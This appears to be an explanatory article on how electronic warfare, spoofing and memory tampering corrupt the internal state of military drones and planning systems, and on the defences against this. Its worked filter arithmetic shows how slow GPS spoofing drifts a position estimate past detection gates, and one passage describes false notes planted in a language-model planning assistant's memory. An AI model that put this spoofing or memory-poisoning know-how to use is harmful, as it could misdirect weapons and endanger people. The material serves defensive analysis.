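# Attacks on the internal state of military AI systems: electronic warfare, memory tampering and defences

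## What an autonomous military system keeps in memory and how an adversary can reach it

An autonomous military system is a machine or program that carries out part of a military task, such as navigating, searching for a target or proposing a plan, without a person directing each step. A drone, for example, steers by stored estimates of its position, speed and heading, and if those estimates are wrong, it flies to the wrong place. A system's internal state is everything it holds in memory that shapes its next action, including these estimates, records of nearby objects, maps, its operating mode, files, the weights of its recognition models and any notes it keeps. The oldest way to corrupt internal state is electronic warfare, the military use of radio energy to deny, deceive or exploit an opponent's sensors, navigation and communications. An adversary can also corrupt it through data networks,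 hardware and stored files.

Systems of this kind are already in service. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists examples from public data for 2019 to 2024, including Russia's Lancet, a drone that finds a target and crashes into it, and Project Maven, a US command system. Drones in Ukraine now carry stored pictures of tanks and trucks, and they compare the terrain below with a loaded map when jamming cuts off satellite navigation, according to *Without GPS and constant communication*, a survey of expert opinion by the news agency UNN.

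### What one drone holds during a flight

Plover, a reconnaissance drone invented for this example, takes off from a field, flies forty kilometres to a river crossing, photographs the vehicles there and returns. It has a satellite-navigation receiver, motion sensors, a barometer, a compass, a camera, a radio link to a ground station, and a second computer that runs an image-recognition model. Its autopilot resembles PX4, an open-source flight program with detailed public documentation. Secret military autopilots may differ from PX4, but PX4 is also used outside hobby drones. The company Auterion builds drone computers that run it, and Wilson and Donnelly's *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*, relying on press reports, puts the number supplied to Ukraine at 33,000.

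The fastest-changing part of Plover's memory holds its estimates. PX4's navigation filter is a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the state and then corrects the prediction with each measurement. It continuously estimates the drone's orientation, velocity and position, the wind, the height of the ground below, the local magnetic field and the errors of the drone's own motion sensors. Most motion-sensor drivers take 1,000 samples a second and publish data 250 times a second, according to PX4's documentation. A single bad reading has only a brief effect because good readings soon correct the estimate, but the effect of a stream of bad readings lasts at least as long as someone keeps sending them.

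The US Federal Aviation Administration warns in its definition of spoofing (false satellite signals) that "effects can persist after the spoofing has ended" (RNT Foundation, *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide*, 2026). IFALPA (2025), the international federation of airline pilots' associations, adds that some aircraft systems may not recover even after the aircraft has left the affected area. PX4's documentation suggests one way this could happen in a drone. The filter treats satellite height as a reference that does not drift, and uses it to estimate the barometer's error. If the satellite height is false, the filter can include part of that error in its correction for a barometer that is working properly, and the correction stays in memory until the filter re-estimates it from true heights.

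Tracks and maps change more slowly. When Plover's camera detects a truck at the crossing, the software opens a track, the stored record of one object it is following. Each matching detection refreshes the track, and the software deletes it after some seconds without a match. A false track therefore disappears quickly unless new detections keep matching it. Map errors can last longer, because Plover corrects a wrongly mapped obstacle only if it observes the same spot again, and on a route that passes each hill once it may never do so. The error then lasts for the flight, or for several flights if the crew saves the map and reloads it.

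The system also stores its operating mode. At any moment Plover is following its mission, holding position, returning or landing, and one module of PX4 contains the logic for switching between modes and reacting to failures. The mode helps determine Plover's permissions, meaning the actions the software may currently carry out without new human input, such as crossing a boundary or sending a truck's coordinates to an artillery unit. Some of the data in this class expire by design. Auterion's *Security & Access Control* explains that a drone under manual control keeps using the last stick command it received until a timeout, half a second by default, declares the connection lost. A mode, however, stays in force until a command or an event replaces it, and operators can exempt some modes from the automatic reaction to a lost ground link. The stored home position is worse still, because a false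 one has no visible effect on the outward flight but determines where the aircraft goes when it turns back.

The next kind of memory is loaded files, which nothing normally overwrites in flight. The memory card of a PX4 drone holds parameters, the mission file, firmware for attached devices and flight logs. ArduPilot, a second open-source autopilot, also stores rally points and terrain data, according to *Storage and EEPROM management*. Plover also carries reference images, cryptographic keys and the weights of its recognition model, which are the numbers fixed in training that determine what the model labels as a truck. A false waypoint lasts until somebody loads a new mission, and altered weights last until the next model update. Altered firmware, the low-level program that runs the hardware, can last for the life of the aircraft.

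Designers can reduce how long some of this data is stored. Auterion's computers can keep missions, boundaries and safe landing points in working memory only, so that they are lost when the power goes off, and a secure mode deletes the home position and the mission after landing. Auterion offers both features to keep this information from anyone who finds the drone. They also limit a false waypoint to one flight, unless the ground station has stored the same waypoint and loads it again before the next flight.

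The last class is found at headquarters. Suppose the staff who plan Plover's flights use an assistant built on a large language model, a program trained on text to answer questions and draft plans. It keeps notes, summaries of earlier sessions and a store of reports from which it retrieves passages. If one note wrongly states that the eastern bridge is unguarded, no sensor will correct it. The note stays until a person or a program deletes it, and the assistant may meanwhile copy the claim into new summaries that survive the deletion. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Defense Llama, a language-model system for command work and summarising reports, as demonstrated but not yet deployed in the period they cover. Vignard had already pointed out in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the United Nations disarmament institute, that decision aids "at rest"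 could be as open to attack as weapons in motion.

### Four kinds of access

An adversary can reach this memory in four ways. Radio access means sending energy or imitation signals at the drone's antennas and sensors from a distance. Data-link or network access means delivering a message that the software will process as a command, an upload or a shared report. The message may well travel by radio too, but it has to pass any checks the software makes on its contents. Physical access could come from a technician with a cable, an intruder in a hangar, or an enemy who recovers a crashed aircraft. Supply-chain access means altering a component, a software library or a model before the user receives it.

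| Internal state | Radio from a distance | Data link or network | Physical contact or capture | Supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates of position, speed, time | Yes, through false or drowned-out signals | Yes, if the drone accepts outside position or correction data | Yes, by disturbing sensors or circuits | Yes, through faulty sensors or firmware |
| Tracks and maps | Yes, through radar, camera and other sensors | Yes, if units share tracks or maps | Yes, through saved maps | Yes, through faulty software or supplied maps |
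| Mode and permissions | Indirectly: jamming the link can trigger the lost-link action | Yes, through false commands | Yes, through settings | Yes, through altered defaults |
| Firmware, missions, images, weights, keys | Not by signals to sensors alone | Yes, if the link accepts uploads | Yes | Yes |
| Stored text in planning systems | No direct route | Yes, through messages and documents that the system reads | Yes, through terminals and disks | Yes, through supplied documents or software |

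A "yes" in the table means that a route exists, though defences may block it. The routes are well documented for drones in general. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that rewrite firmware over a local network or the internet, and attacks on databases that alter flight paths or switch off no-fly zones. Hardware is harder to reach. A table of attacks in *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) links fault injection (disturbing a circuit physically or electrically so that it computes or stores a wrong value) to physical access, and malicious circuitry to an untrusted supply chain.

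Jamming is listed under "mode" because an enemy who cannot forge a valid command can still change Plover's mode by jamming the link with noise. Plover will then carry out whatever reaction its crew chose in advance. The choices that Auterion lists include holding position, returning, landing and terminating the flight.

Attacks can cross the boundaries between the columns. Shrestha and colleagues describe a 2011 virus that recorded the keystrokes of US Predator and Reaper drone pilots at Creech Air Force Base. It crossed the separation between classified and public networks on removable drives, and so reached a network with no outside connection. Nothing in their account shows that the virus changed any data, so the case is evidence that malware can reach an isolated network, but not that it corrupted the state of a system there.

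Supply-chain access has the widest scope because it comes before the other kinds of access and can affect many systems at once. Vignard noted that militaries adopt civilian components that were not designed to military security standards, and that every weapon of a class may have the same software flaw. She added that the longer a system stays deployed and out of contact, the longer an adversary has to find a weakness, and the harder it is for the system's operators to know whether it still works as intended.

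### Why missing data shows and false data may not

Jamming drowns a signal in noise so that the receiver cannot use it, while spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, makes the same distinction for pilots. Security engineers apply it to every kind of data. They class jamming as an attack on availability, which means having the data when the system needs them, and spoofing as an attack on integrity, which means that the data are correct and nobody has altered them without authority.

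Software needs only a clock to detect missing data. PX4, for example, stops using a satellite receiver that has published nothing for two seconds. A false position passes this test because it arrives on schedule and in the right format. To reject it, the software must compare it with an independent source, which may not be available. According to its documentation, PX4's default arrangement, a single filter fed by pre-selected sensors, protects against loss of data but not against inaccurate data that the filter and controls cannot compensate for. The problem is worst at start-up, when the software has no earlier position to compare against and so cannot detect a false satellite position automatically. A person has to notice that the drone is in the wrong place on the map.

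Experience in civil aviation supports this. Jamming usually has immediate and noticeable effects, while spoofing is harder to detect and poses a higher risk, according to a GPS World report on an EASA bulletin. The effects of spoofing may not be apparent to flight crews at first, according to a meeting paper from ICAO, the United Nations civil aviation agency. This evidence concerns airliners with two pilots watching the instruments. Plover has nobody on board, and nobody is watching it when its link is down, so there is little reason to expect it to detect spoofing better unless its designers have built the comparison into the software.

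False data can still sometimes be detected. According to AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*, the FAA's guide teaches pilots to look for sudden time shifts, disagreements between position sources and false terrain warnings. Each of these signs is a contradiction between two pieces of data, so a false value that contradicts no other data produces none of them.

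Settings that help a drone recover from a lost satellite signal can also make a false signal more dangerous. PX4's default mode is designed for conditions where satellite navigation is generally reliable and expected to return after an interruption. If a crew switches satellite data back on in mid-flight while the signal is false, the drone resets to the false position, which PX4's documentation calls "potentially dangerous". The alternative mode is designed for conditions where the signal may be gone for good, and it rejects a position far from the drone's own estimate. This is safer against spoofing, but if the drone's estimate has drifted a long way, it may also reject a true position.

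### Hashes, keys, tags and signatures

Much of the defence against false messages and altered files rests on a few cryptographic tools, and Plover's crew can use all of them.

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that a public formula computes from any data. The formula SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. If the crew note the hash of Plover's mission file in the evening and compute it again at dawn, the two hashes will differ if even one digit of a waypoint has changed. But anyone can compute a hash, so an intruder who can replace both the file and the noted hash can make them match.

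A secret key, a long random number that only the trusted parties hold, closes that gap. It is like a password that machines exchange in advance. In MAVLink, a message format that drones and ground stations commonly use, the autopilot and the ground station both store the same 32-byte key.

With a key, the ground station can attach a message authentication code, a short tag that shows that a message came from a key holder and that nobody has changed it. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* gives the recipe:

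tag = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + header + payload + checksum + link number + time stamp)

The plus signs mean that the sender joins the items end to end. Suppose the ground station sends "climb to 300 metres" and an enemy changes it to 30. Plover recomputes the tag from the altered message and its own copy of the key, finds a mismatch and discards the command. An enemy who lacks the key and guesses a tag at random has one chance in about 281 trillion of being right. A valid tag does not guarantee that the content is true. If a false satellite signal has given Plover the wrong position, the drone will report that position to the ground with a valid tag.

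A tag also doesn't stop an enemy from recording a genuine "return home" command on Monday and sending it again, tag included, on Tuesday. The defence is a freshness check, which rejects old messages that are sent again. MAVLink puts a time stamp inside the tagged data, counted in steps of ten microseconds, and the stamp must rise with every message on a link. Plover discards a message if its stamp is older than the last one accepted on that link, or more than a minute behind Plover's own clock. The clock is also part of the internal state. MAVLink's guidance is that a device without its own clock should update its time from the satellite signal, so a false satellite time can disturb the freshness check.

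A digital signature authenticates data as a tag does, but it uses two different keys. A private key creates the signature, and the matching public key can only check it. MAVLink's 48-bit tag, though called a signature, is a message authentication code because both ends hold the same key. Plover's manufacturer could sign each firmware file with a private key that never leaves the factory, and every Plover would carry only the public key.

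The difference between a shared key and a public key matters when an enemy captures a drone. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* explains that the autopilot accepts a new shared key only over a USB cable, so remote attackers can't change it. The autopilot stores that key in a file on the memory card, and whoever holds the card may be able to read the key and forge commands to any other drone that uses it. The public key lets the captor check the manufacturer's firmware but not sign a false version.

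## False satellite signals and the position estimate

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position by comparing how long signals from several satellites took to arrive. The satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up (The Independent, *Europe’s risk from Ukrainian drones as Russia’s jamming tech throws them off*, 2026), so their signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground. The cybersecurity expert Alexander Litreev says in The Insider's *Lithuania says Russia can falsify GPS signals up to 280 miles deep* that a spoofer therefore needs only an imitation slightly "louder" than the real signal.

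The autopilot steers by the estimate in its Kalman filter, not by the receiver's output. An attacker who has deceived the receiver must still get the false position past the filter's check to change that estimate.

### One cycle of the filter

The filter performs four steps each time a satellite position arrives. The example here uses a single number, the distance Plover has flown along its route to the river crossing, with ten satellite positions arriving each second. A real filter handles many quantities together, but the logic is the same.

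The filter first predicts the new distance from the old one:

x_pred = x_old + v × t

Here x_old is the stored estimate, v is the speed that the filter derives from the motion sensors, and t is the time since the last update. If the stored distance is 10,000 metres and Plover flies at 20 metres per second, the filter predicts a distance of 10,002 metres a tenth of a second later. The filter also stores the prediction's uncertainty as a variance P, the square of the typical error. In this example P is 1 m², so the prediction is typically wrong by about a metre.

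Next comes the innovation, the difference between the measurement and the prediction:

innovation = z − x_pred

The satellite receiver gives a distance z. If z is 10,005 metres, the innovation is 3 metres. Some disagreement is normal because the measured and predicted distances both contain errors. The receiver's errors have a variance R of 4 m², which corresponds to a typical error of 2 metres. Variances of independent errors add, so the innovation has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 m² and a typical spread of √5, or about 2.24 metres.

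The filter rejects a measurement if its innovation exceeds a limit called the gate. Engineers often set the gate at three spreads, which is 6.7 metres here, so the filter accepts a measurement with an innovation of 3 metres.

Finally the filter corrects its prediction:

x_new = x_pred + K × innovation, where K = P / (P + R)

The gain, K, is the share of the innovation that the filter adds to its prediction. Here it is 1/5, or 0.2, so the new estimate is 10,002 + 0.2 × 3 = 10,002.6 metres. The correction lowers the variance of the estimate to 0.8 m². If errors in the motion sensors add 0.2 m² before each new reading, P returns to 1 m², and the gain and variances are the same in every cycle.

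This choice of K minimises the expected squared error if P and R describe the errors correctly and the errors average to zero. A spoofer breaks the second condition by choosing the receiver's error.

### How a small offset becomes a large error

Suppose a crude spoofer suddenly shifts the reported position by 100 metres. The innovation is about 45 spreads, so the gate rejects the measurement and the estimate stays where it was.

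A patient spoofer keeps the false position only 2 metres ahead of the filter's prediction. The innovation of 2 metres is smaller than the spread of ordinary errors, so it passes, and the filter moves its estimate forward by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 metres. The next prediction starts from this shifted estimate, so the spoofer moves the false position to stay 2 metres ahead, and the estimate shifts by another 0.4 metres. After 250 updates, or 25 seconds, the estimate is 100 metres wrong, and Plover photographs a field 100 metres short of the crossing.

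The gate accepted every false reading because it compares each reading with the prediction, which already contains the earlier false corrections. The stored uncertainty, P, doesn't reveal the attack either, because the filter calculates it from assumptions about the sensors and not from the readings. After 250 false updates, P is still 1 m². If the spoofer then switches off, the true signal returns with an innovation of 100 metres, and the gate rejects it.

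Tightening the gate is a poor remedy because it rejects more genuine readings. A gate set at three standard deviations already rejects about one in 370, and a gate narrow enough to exclude a 2-metre innovation would reject more than a third.

Averaging works better. Honest innovations scatter on both sides of zero, so the average of 25 of them has a spread of only 2.24/√25, or 0.45 metres. A steady offset of 2 metres is then about 4.5 spreads from zero, which chance would produce less than once in 100,000 tries. The alarm comes after two and a half seconds, by which time the estimate has moved 10 metres. But a limit of three spreads on the average is 1.34 metres, and a spoofer who keeps the offset below that still passes. Longer averages lower the limit again without reaching zero:

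| Test at three spreads | Largest steady offset that passes | Movement of the estimate per update | Time to a 100 m error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each innovation alone | 6.7 m | 1.34 m | 7.5 seconds |
| Average of 25 | 1.34 m | 0.27 m | 37 seconds |
| Average of 400 | 0.34 m | 0.07 m | 2.5 minutes |

The test limits the speed of the drift but not its final size. In practice the limits are also looser than those in the table, because reflections from buildings and disturbances in the atmosphere can push positions calculated from genuine satellite signals in the same direction for minutes. A long average that ignored this would raise many false alarms.

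Better motion sensors slow the drift too. If P were 0.1 m² instead of 1, the gain would fall to about 0.024, and it would take more than 2,000 updates for the same 2-metre offset to produce a 100-metre error.

While a filter rejects readings, it cannot correct its prediction, so P grows by 0.2 m² each time. After about 5,500 rejections, or roughly nine minutes, the gate in this example would have widened to 100 metres. The original crude jump would then pass, and because the gain would be above 0.99, a single reading would move the estimate almost all the way to the false position. Designers want this behaviour when a genuine signal returns after a long gap, but it means that a filter without other checks may only delay accepting a persistent false signal.

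Limiting the final error requires information that the spoofer doesn't control, such as a camera image matched to a map. Control theorists have proved that some attacks can't be detected from the corrupted data alone. Authenticating satellite signals would keep many false positions out of the filter.

### Slow drift against PX4 in simulation

Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025) tested spoofing on a real autopilot, PX4, which Plover's autopilot resembles. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, they ran PX4 in a flight simulator and replaced the simulated satellite positions with false ones before the filter received them. PX4 computes a test ratio from each innovation and discards the reading if the ratio exceeds 1. It treats a long run of discarded readings as a sign of spoofing or an abnormal sensor.

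Over 35 seconds of false positions, the estimate and the true position moved about 0.00035 degrees apart, or roughly 39 metres, and the ratio never exceeded 1. The researchers round this drift to 1 metre per second. The paper gives the size of the change as 0.0003 degrees every three seconds in one place and 0.00003 in another, but only the smaller number fits the 39 metres and the 1 metre per second. The researchers add that a spoofer can keep the ratio below 0.2, so PX4 may accept a faster drift than the 1 metre per second that worked in their test.

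At that speed the error could become large on a long flight. Plover needs about 33 minutes to fly 40 kilometres at 20 metres per second, so a drift of 1 metre per second would put the estimate 2 kilometres off by the end. But the spoofer would have to keep the false signal on the drone all the way and know where the drone really was. Jung and colleagues assume that the attacker measures the drone's true position by radar or by eye and infers the hidden estimate from the way PX4 settles on a false position. They call the need for this precise outside knowledge a fundamental limitation in practice.

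In the other half of their study, they examine how a drifting estimate affects a drone that can avoid obstacles. They used deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with numerical rewards, to train a neural network to fly to a goal through unfamiliar surroundings. Every tenth of a second, the network receives the distance and direction to the goal and a depth image, which records the distance to whatever is in front of the camera. It returns a speed and a turn. The software calculates the distance and direction to the goal from the position estimate, so a false estimate changes the network's input even when the camera works perfectly.

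In many recent designs, the network processes the image through several layers and takes in the few numbers about position much later. The researchers argue that those numbers therefore have a relatively large effect on the output. The same arrangement of obstacles can lead to different actions depending on where the goal appears to be.

They tested this in a second simulator. They first placed no limit on the false positions and assumed that the attacker knew the network and could predict its camera image. They searched for positions that would steer the drone into an obstacle, and the drone collided. Without the attack, it flew accurately to its goal. They then limited the shift to 0.1 metres every tenth of a second, the speed taken from the PX4 test. The obstacle was 100 metres from the start and the goal was 150 metres away. They shifted the estimate so that the goal appeared to lie towards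 the obstacle, and the drone collided both when the goal was directly behind the obstacle and when it was 30 metres to one side.

The team had difficulty connecting the neural network to the PX4 spoofing set-up, so they ran the two in separate simulators and copied the drift speed from one to the other. They also show individual flight paths rather than a success rate over many flights, and they used no radio transmitter or real aircraft. The PX4 result is the more reliable of the two because it came from the actual filter software, and it agrees with the arithmetic above. The collisions show that a working camera doesn't necessarily protect a drone from a false position if one network combines the camera and position data.

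### When the attacker can read the filter

*Predictable by Design, Vulnerable by Nature*, by Kim, Narendran and colleagues, examines an attacker whose malicious software is already running on the drone. The software can read the filter's prediction, which a radio spoofer would have to guess, and changes the satellite data before they reach the filter. The study excludes radio spoofing, so it provides little evidence of what an enemy with a transmitter could achieve. It does measure how much error a filter can accumulate without an alarm when the attacker is well informed.

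For safety, engineers want an estimator whose output changes only by a limited amount when its input changes a little, because they can then analyse it and give guarantees about it. The researchers point out that this regularity also lets a neural network learn to imitate the estimator from recorded inputs and outputs, without access to its internal logic. They trained such imitations on simulated PX4 flights with random movements, then trained another network against the imitations to produce false satellite values that kept the innovation small while the position error grew.

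One version of the attack, called "no correction", makes the reading match the prediction. The innovation is then zero, so the K × innovation term in the update formula is also zero and the filter keeps its prediction. Small errors from the motion sensors accumulate as though the drone had no satellite receiver, yet the software still records a healthy signal. The second version, "direction bias", allows a slightly larger innovation to push the drone towards a chosen side.

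The team ran both versions ten times on each of three simulated missions and compared them with six simple attacks, such as a constant or a slowly growing offset. They used two detectors, PX4's own test and a stricter one with thresholds set from normal flights of the same mission. The stricter thresholds would have had to be looser to avoid all false alarms. The table gives the average deviation in metres before an alarm, first under PX4's test and then under the stricter one.

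| Simulated mission | Best of the six simple attacks | No correction | Direction bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying in circles | 2.8 / 0.1 | 110.6 / 77.1 | 23.8 / 23.8 |
| Flying a triangle | 2.7 / 0.1 | 3.6 / 3.6 | 11.1 / 11.1 |
| Hovering | 2.8 / immediate alarm | 50.6 / 17.7 | 289.3 / 9.5 |

The comparison with the simple attacks is less impressive because the team limited those attacks to offsets of about 1 metre or 1 metre per second. They could never have moved the drone far, and none of them triggered PX4's own test. The hovering results are more useful to a designer. The stricter detector cut the deviation during hovering from 289 metres to less than 10, probably because a hovering drone makes few ordinary movements that could mask a false one, but it made no difference on the triangle.

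Kim and colleagues also flew a real quadcopter indoors, where cameras on the walls supplied its position in place of satellites. They trained the attack on about an hour of random flights. The attack pushed the drone roughly a metre off its path, close to the safety net, and they had to stop the motors. The attack code ran inside PX4's estimation module, so the flight confirms that the method works on real hardware once an intruder can run code there, but it doesn't show how an intruder would gain that access.

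The team also tested the attack against SAVIOR, a research detector with a more detailed model of how the vehicle moves. The attack produced up to 2.5 metres more error than normal without raising an alarm. This is weak evidence, because SAVIOR's original code was written for a discontinued drone and the team's adapted version raised alarms during ordinary take-offs. The team concludes that a detector based on the vehicle's movements alone is probably insufficient, and recommends protecting important data inside the system and adding redundancy.

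### Texas, and the drone that Iran captured

In June 2012, Todd Humphreys and his group at the University of Texas at Austin transmitted false GPS signals to a small unmanned helicopter hovering at White Sands, New Mexico. The signals made its estimated height rise, so the autopilot descended to compensate, and a safety pilot took over before the helicopter hit the ground. In 2013, the group used false GPS signals to steer a yacht off course in the Mediterranean, with the consent of those on board. Kim and colleagues list the group's 2014 paper on the drone among attacks that need special hardware or a line of sight to the target.

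These demonstrations showed that a transmitter can shift a real vehicle's stored position far enough to change its path. Both vehicles used civilian GPS signals, which carried no authentication, and their owners were cooperating.

Iran's claim is older and much less certain. In December 2011 Iranian television showed a largely intact RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth reconnaissance drone. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* newspaper that specialists had jammed the drone's communications and then sent it false GPS positions, so that it landed in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan. The United States acknowledged that it had lost the drone and asked for it back, but American officials blamed a malfunction.

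Nobody has confirmed the spoofing with a public flight log, a recording of the signals or an independent examination of the aircraft. It is also unknown whether the drone was relying on encrypted military GPS, which an outsider can't readily imitate, or on other sensors at the time. The Texas experiment six months later made the Iranian account more plausible in principle, but it isn't evidence that the account is true.

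### The antennas in Kaliningrad

Spoofing is known to be used in the present war, but its extent and effect are still in question. The most specific public figures come from Darius Kuliešius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator. Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026) reports that he said on 26 May 2026 that Russia had increased its spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, from three in early 2025 to 36. He put their range at up to 450 kilometres. The regulator's map of the area that false signals could affect includes the three Baltic states, most of Poland and parts of Finland, Sweden and Belarus.

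Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja zwiększyła możliwości spoofingu GPS. Zakłócenia mogą uderzyć w Polskę* and LB.ua's *У Литві заявили що Росія може підміняти GPS-сигнали до 450 км вглиб* (2026) both report that the regulator analysed disturbances in ADS-B, the system through which aircraft broadcast their own positions, and this is fairly clearly the basis for the reported reach. Most aircraft take that position from satellite navigation, so an aircraft that has accepted a false signal broadcasts a false position, which anyone with a receiver on the ground can record.

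That method can't easily produce a count of antennas, and none of these reports explains where the number 36 comes from. The regulator may have used direction-finding equipment, satellite images or intelligence from allies. The news stories don't corroborate one another on this point, because they all go back to the same official. Litreev told The Insider that the Lithuanian estimates were "quite realistic", but that the number of transmitters could change constantly. The Insider adds that Polish researchers traced jamming to two military sites in Kaliningrad in July 2025, which supports the location but not the count.

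Another reason to treat the 450-kilometre figure with care is that it was measured with high-flying aircraft, so it probably overstates the danger to a drone close to the ground. Signals at these frequencies travel nearly in straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits how far a transmitter on the ground can reach. A standard approximation puts this radio horizon, in kilometres, at about 4.1 times the square root of the receiver's height in metres. That is about 450 kilometres for an airliner at 12,000 metres, which happens to match the regulator's figure, but only about 40 kilometres for a drone at 100 metres, or somewhat more if the transmitter's antenna stands on a mast. Strong interference can spread past the horizon. Kuliešius told Reuters that online bus schedules in Klaipėda, 50 kilometres from the border, stop working when interference peaks.

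Russia has repeatedly rejected European complaints of electronic interference and blamed them on Western smear tactics. Its embassy in Vilnius did not immediately reply when Reuters asked about the antennas.

Later reports add a little. 15min's *Palydovas parodė, ką Rusija dislokavusi Kaliningrade* describes a radar image, published by the Finnish satellite company ICEYE, of a Krasukha-2 electronic-warfare system in Kaliningrad. Manufacturers built the Krasukha-2 mainly to jam airborne radar, so the image confirms a military electronic-warfare presence there without testing Lithuania's number. *Последствията след тревогата и стрелбата в Калининград* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, repeats a post from a social-media account about stronger GPS interference over the Baltic states and Kaliningrad on 22 November 2026, after a suspected Ukrainian drone attack there. A single account is thin evidence,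 but the timing fits what Kuliešius had said in May about peaks during Ukrainian attacks. (The Insider links the peaks to Russian strikes on Ukraine instead, which looks like a slip, since Reuters and LB.ua both give the opposite account of the same interview.)

### Were the Baltic drones steered or lost?

In the spring of 2026, Ukrainian drones repeatedly came down in countries that Ukraine did not intend to hit. The Independent reports that one crashed into the chimney of an Estonian power plant, that drones struck empty fuel tanks in Latvia, and that one carrying explosives crashed in Lithuania after approaching undetected. On 19 May, a Romanian fighter shot down another Ukrainian drone over southern Estonia. Nobody had been killed or injured by 21 May, but Latvia's defence minister and prime minister resigned after the incident there on 7 May.

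Ukrainian officials apologised and said the drones had been flying towards military targets in Russia when Russian electronic interference diverted them. Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, went further, saying Russia was "deliberately" redirecting them into Baltic airspace. *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) describes transmitters in Kaliningrad that take over a drone's navigation and feed it false coordinates, but supports this with official statements rather than technical data. Russia's foreign intelligence service claimed instead that Ukraine was preparing to launch drones from Baltic territory. It gave no evidence, and Ukraine denied that the Baltic states had ever let it use their airspace for strikes.

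Ukraine and Lithuania agree that Russian interference moved the drones, but it is unclear whether anyone chose where they went. If jamming removes the satellite signal, a drone navigates by its motion sensors and gradually drifts off course. If a transmitter broadcasts the same false position over a wide area, drones that accept it will turn in the wrong direction, and drones that reject it will drift as though jammed. Deliberately steering one drone into Estonia would be much harder. Judging by the PX4 study, the operator would need to track that drone continuously and adjust the false signal to its movements.

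The routes make the simpler explanations plausible. Ukraine was attacking the ports of Ust-Luga and Primorsk, close to Estonia and Finland, and its drones flew north along the borders of NATO countries, so a modest error could carry them across. Interference peaked during Ukrainian attacks, but this doesn't show whether Russia meant to send the drones over the border, because it would switch on its transmitters at such times to protect the ports either way.

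Distance also weakens the link with the 36 antennas. Ust-Luga is more than 700 kilometres from Kaliningrad, well beyond even the antennas' claimed range. The Kaliningrad transmitters could have disturbed drones earlier in their flights, especially high-flying ones, but interference near the ports must have come from somewhere else. Litreev mentions Pskov and St Petersburg, both much closer to Estonia, as other places from which signals could reach the Baltic states.

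If the drone kept a log like PX4's, a memory card from one of the wrecks might settle the question. A long run of small innovations in the same direction would point to a slow, controlled drift, whereas a gap in the satellite data or a series of rejected readings would suggest that the drone had lost its way. Kim and colleagues evaded detection in flight but did not test whether a detailed examination of the log would later reveal their attacks. None of the public accounts of the Baltic incidents cites such a log. Diversion by Russian interference therefore remains the likely cause, and nobody has yet produced technical evidence to support the accusation that the drones were deliberately steered into NATO territory.

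## False targets and false maps

An enemy can corrupt a drone's target tracks and maps without interfering with its satellite signal. The drone may then follow the wrong truck, or fly into a hill that is in the wrong place on its map, even when its own position is exactly right. Most published experiments used software for self-driving cars or small commercial drones, so they are better evidence of how such attacks work than of how often they would succeed in war.

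### How a false detection outlives itself

Suppose Plover's camera takes 30 pictures a second and the recognition model draws a box around every truck it finds. The software has to work out which box belongs to which track. It runs a small Kalman filter for each track, predicts where that truck's box should appear next, and compares the new boxes with the predictions. A common measure of fit is the overlap:

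overlap = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one box covers

Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't touch score 0. With several trucks in view, the software chooses the pairing with the smallest total mismatch. Engineers call this step association.

Recognition models make mistakes, so designers make trackers slow to add an object and slow to drop one. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites a recommended setting for 30 frames a second, in which the tracker confirms a new object after 6 frames of detections and deletes a track after 60 frames without a match. Until then, the tracker keeps predicting the object's position from its last known speed, which lets Plover follow a truck that passes behind a barn.

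The same patience preserves errors. With those settings, an attack could run like this:

1. A truck is parked at the crossing and has a confirmed track.
2. In frames 1 to 3, the attack makes the model miss the truck and report a box slightly to its right. The false box still overlaps the prediction, so the software adds it to the truck's track and infers that the truck is moving right.
3. In frame 4 the attack stops and the model finds the real truck again, but the track's prediction has moved too far away to match it.
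4. The software treats the real truck as a new object and doesn't confirm it until frame 9.
5. The old track carries on to the right with nothing underneath it until frame 63.

A tenth of a second of false data has left a phantom truck in memory for two seconds, long enough for it to travel 10 metres at a false speed of 5 metres per second. An entirely invented object needs six false detections before the system tracks it, but then it lasts just as long.

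Persistence also protects the system. An attacker who only hides the truck must hide it for 60 frames in a row, which Jia and colleagues conclude requires a success rate above 98 per cent per frame. Even that understates the difficulty. If each frame had a 59-in-60 chance of success and the failures were independent, the attacker would hide the truck for all 60 frames only about 36 per cent of the time. Ma et al. (2025) still use the 98 per cent threshold to explain why attacks on detection alone seldom affect a self-driving car.

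### Drawing a radar off its target

Radar engineers met this problem decades before anyone tracked trucks with a neural network. A radar sends out a pulse and times the echo:

distance = speed of light × delay / 2

A deception transmitter on an aircraft records a radar's pulse and sends back delayed copies, each of which looks like another aircraft further away. Each microsecond of delay adds 150 metres to the apparent distance. To create a false aircraft closer to the radar, the transmitter has to send its copy before the real pulse arrives, which is difficult if the radar varies its pulses unpredictably.

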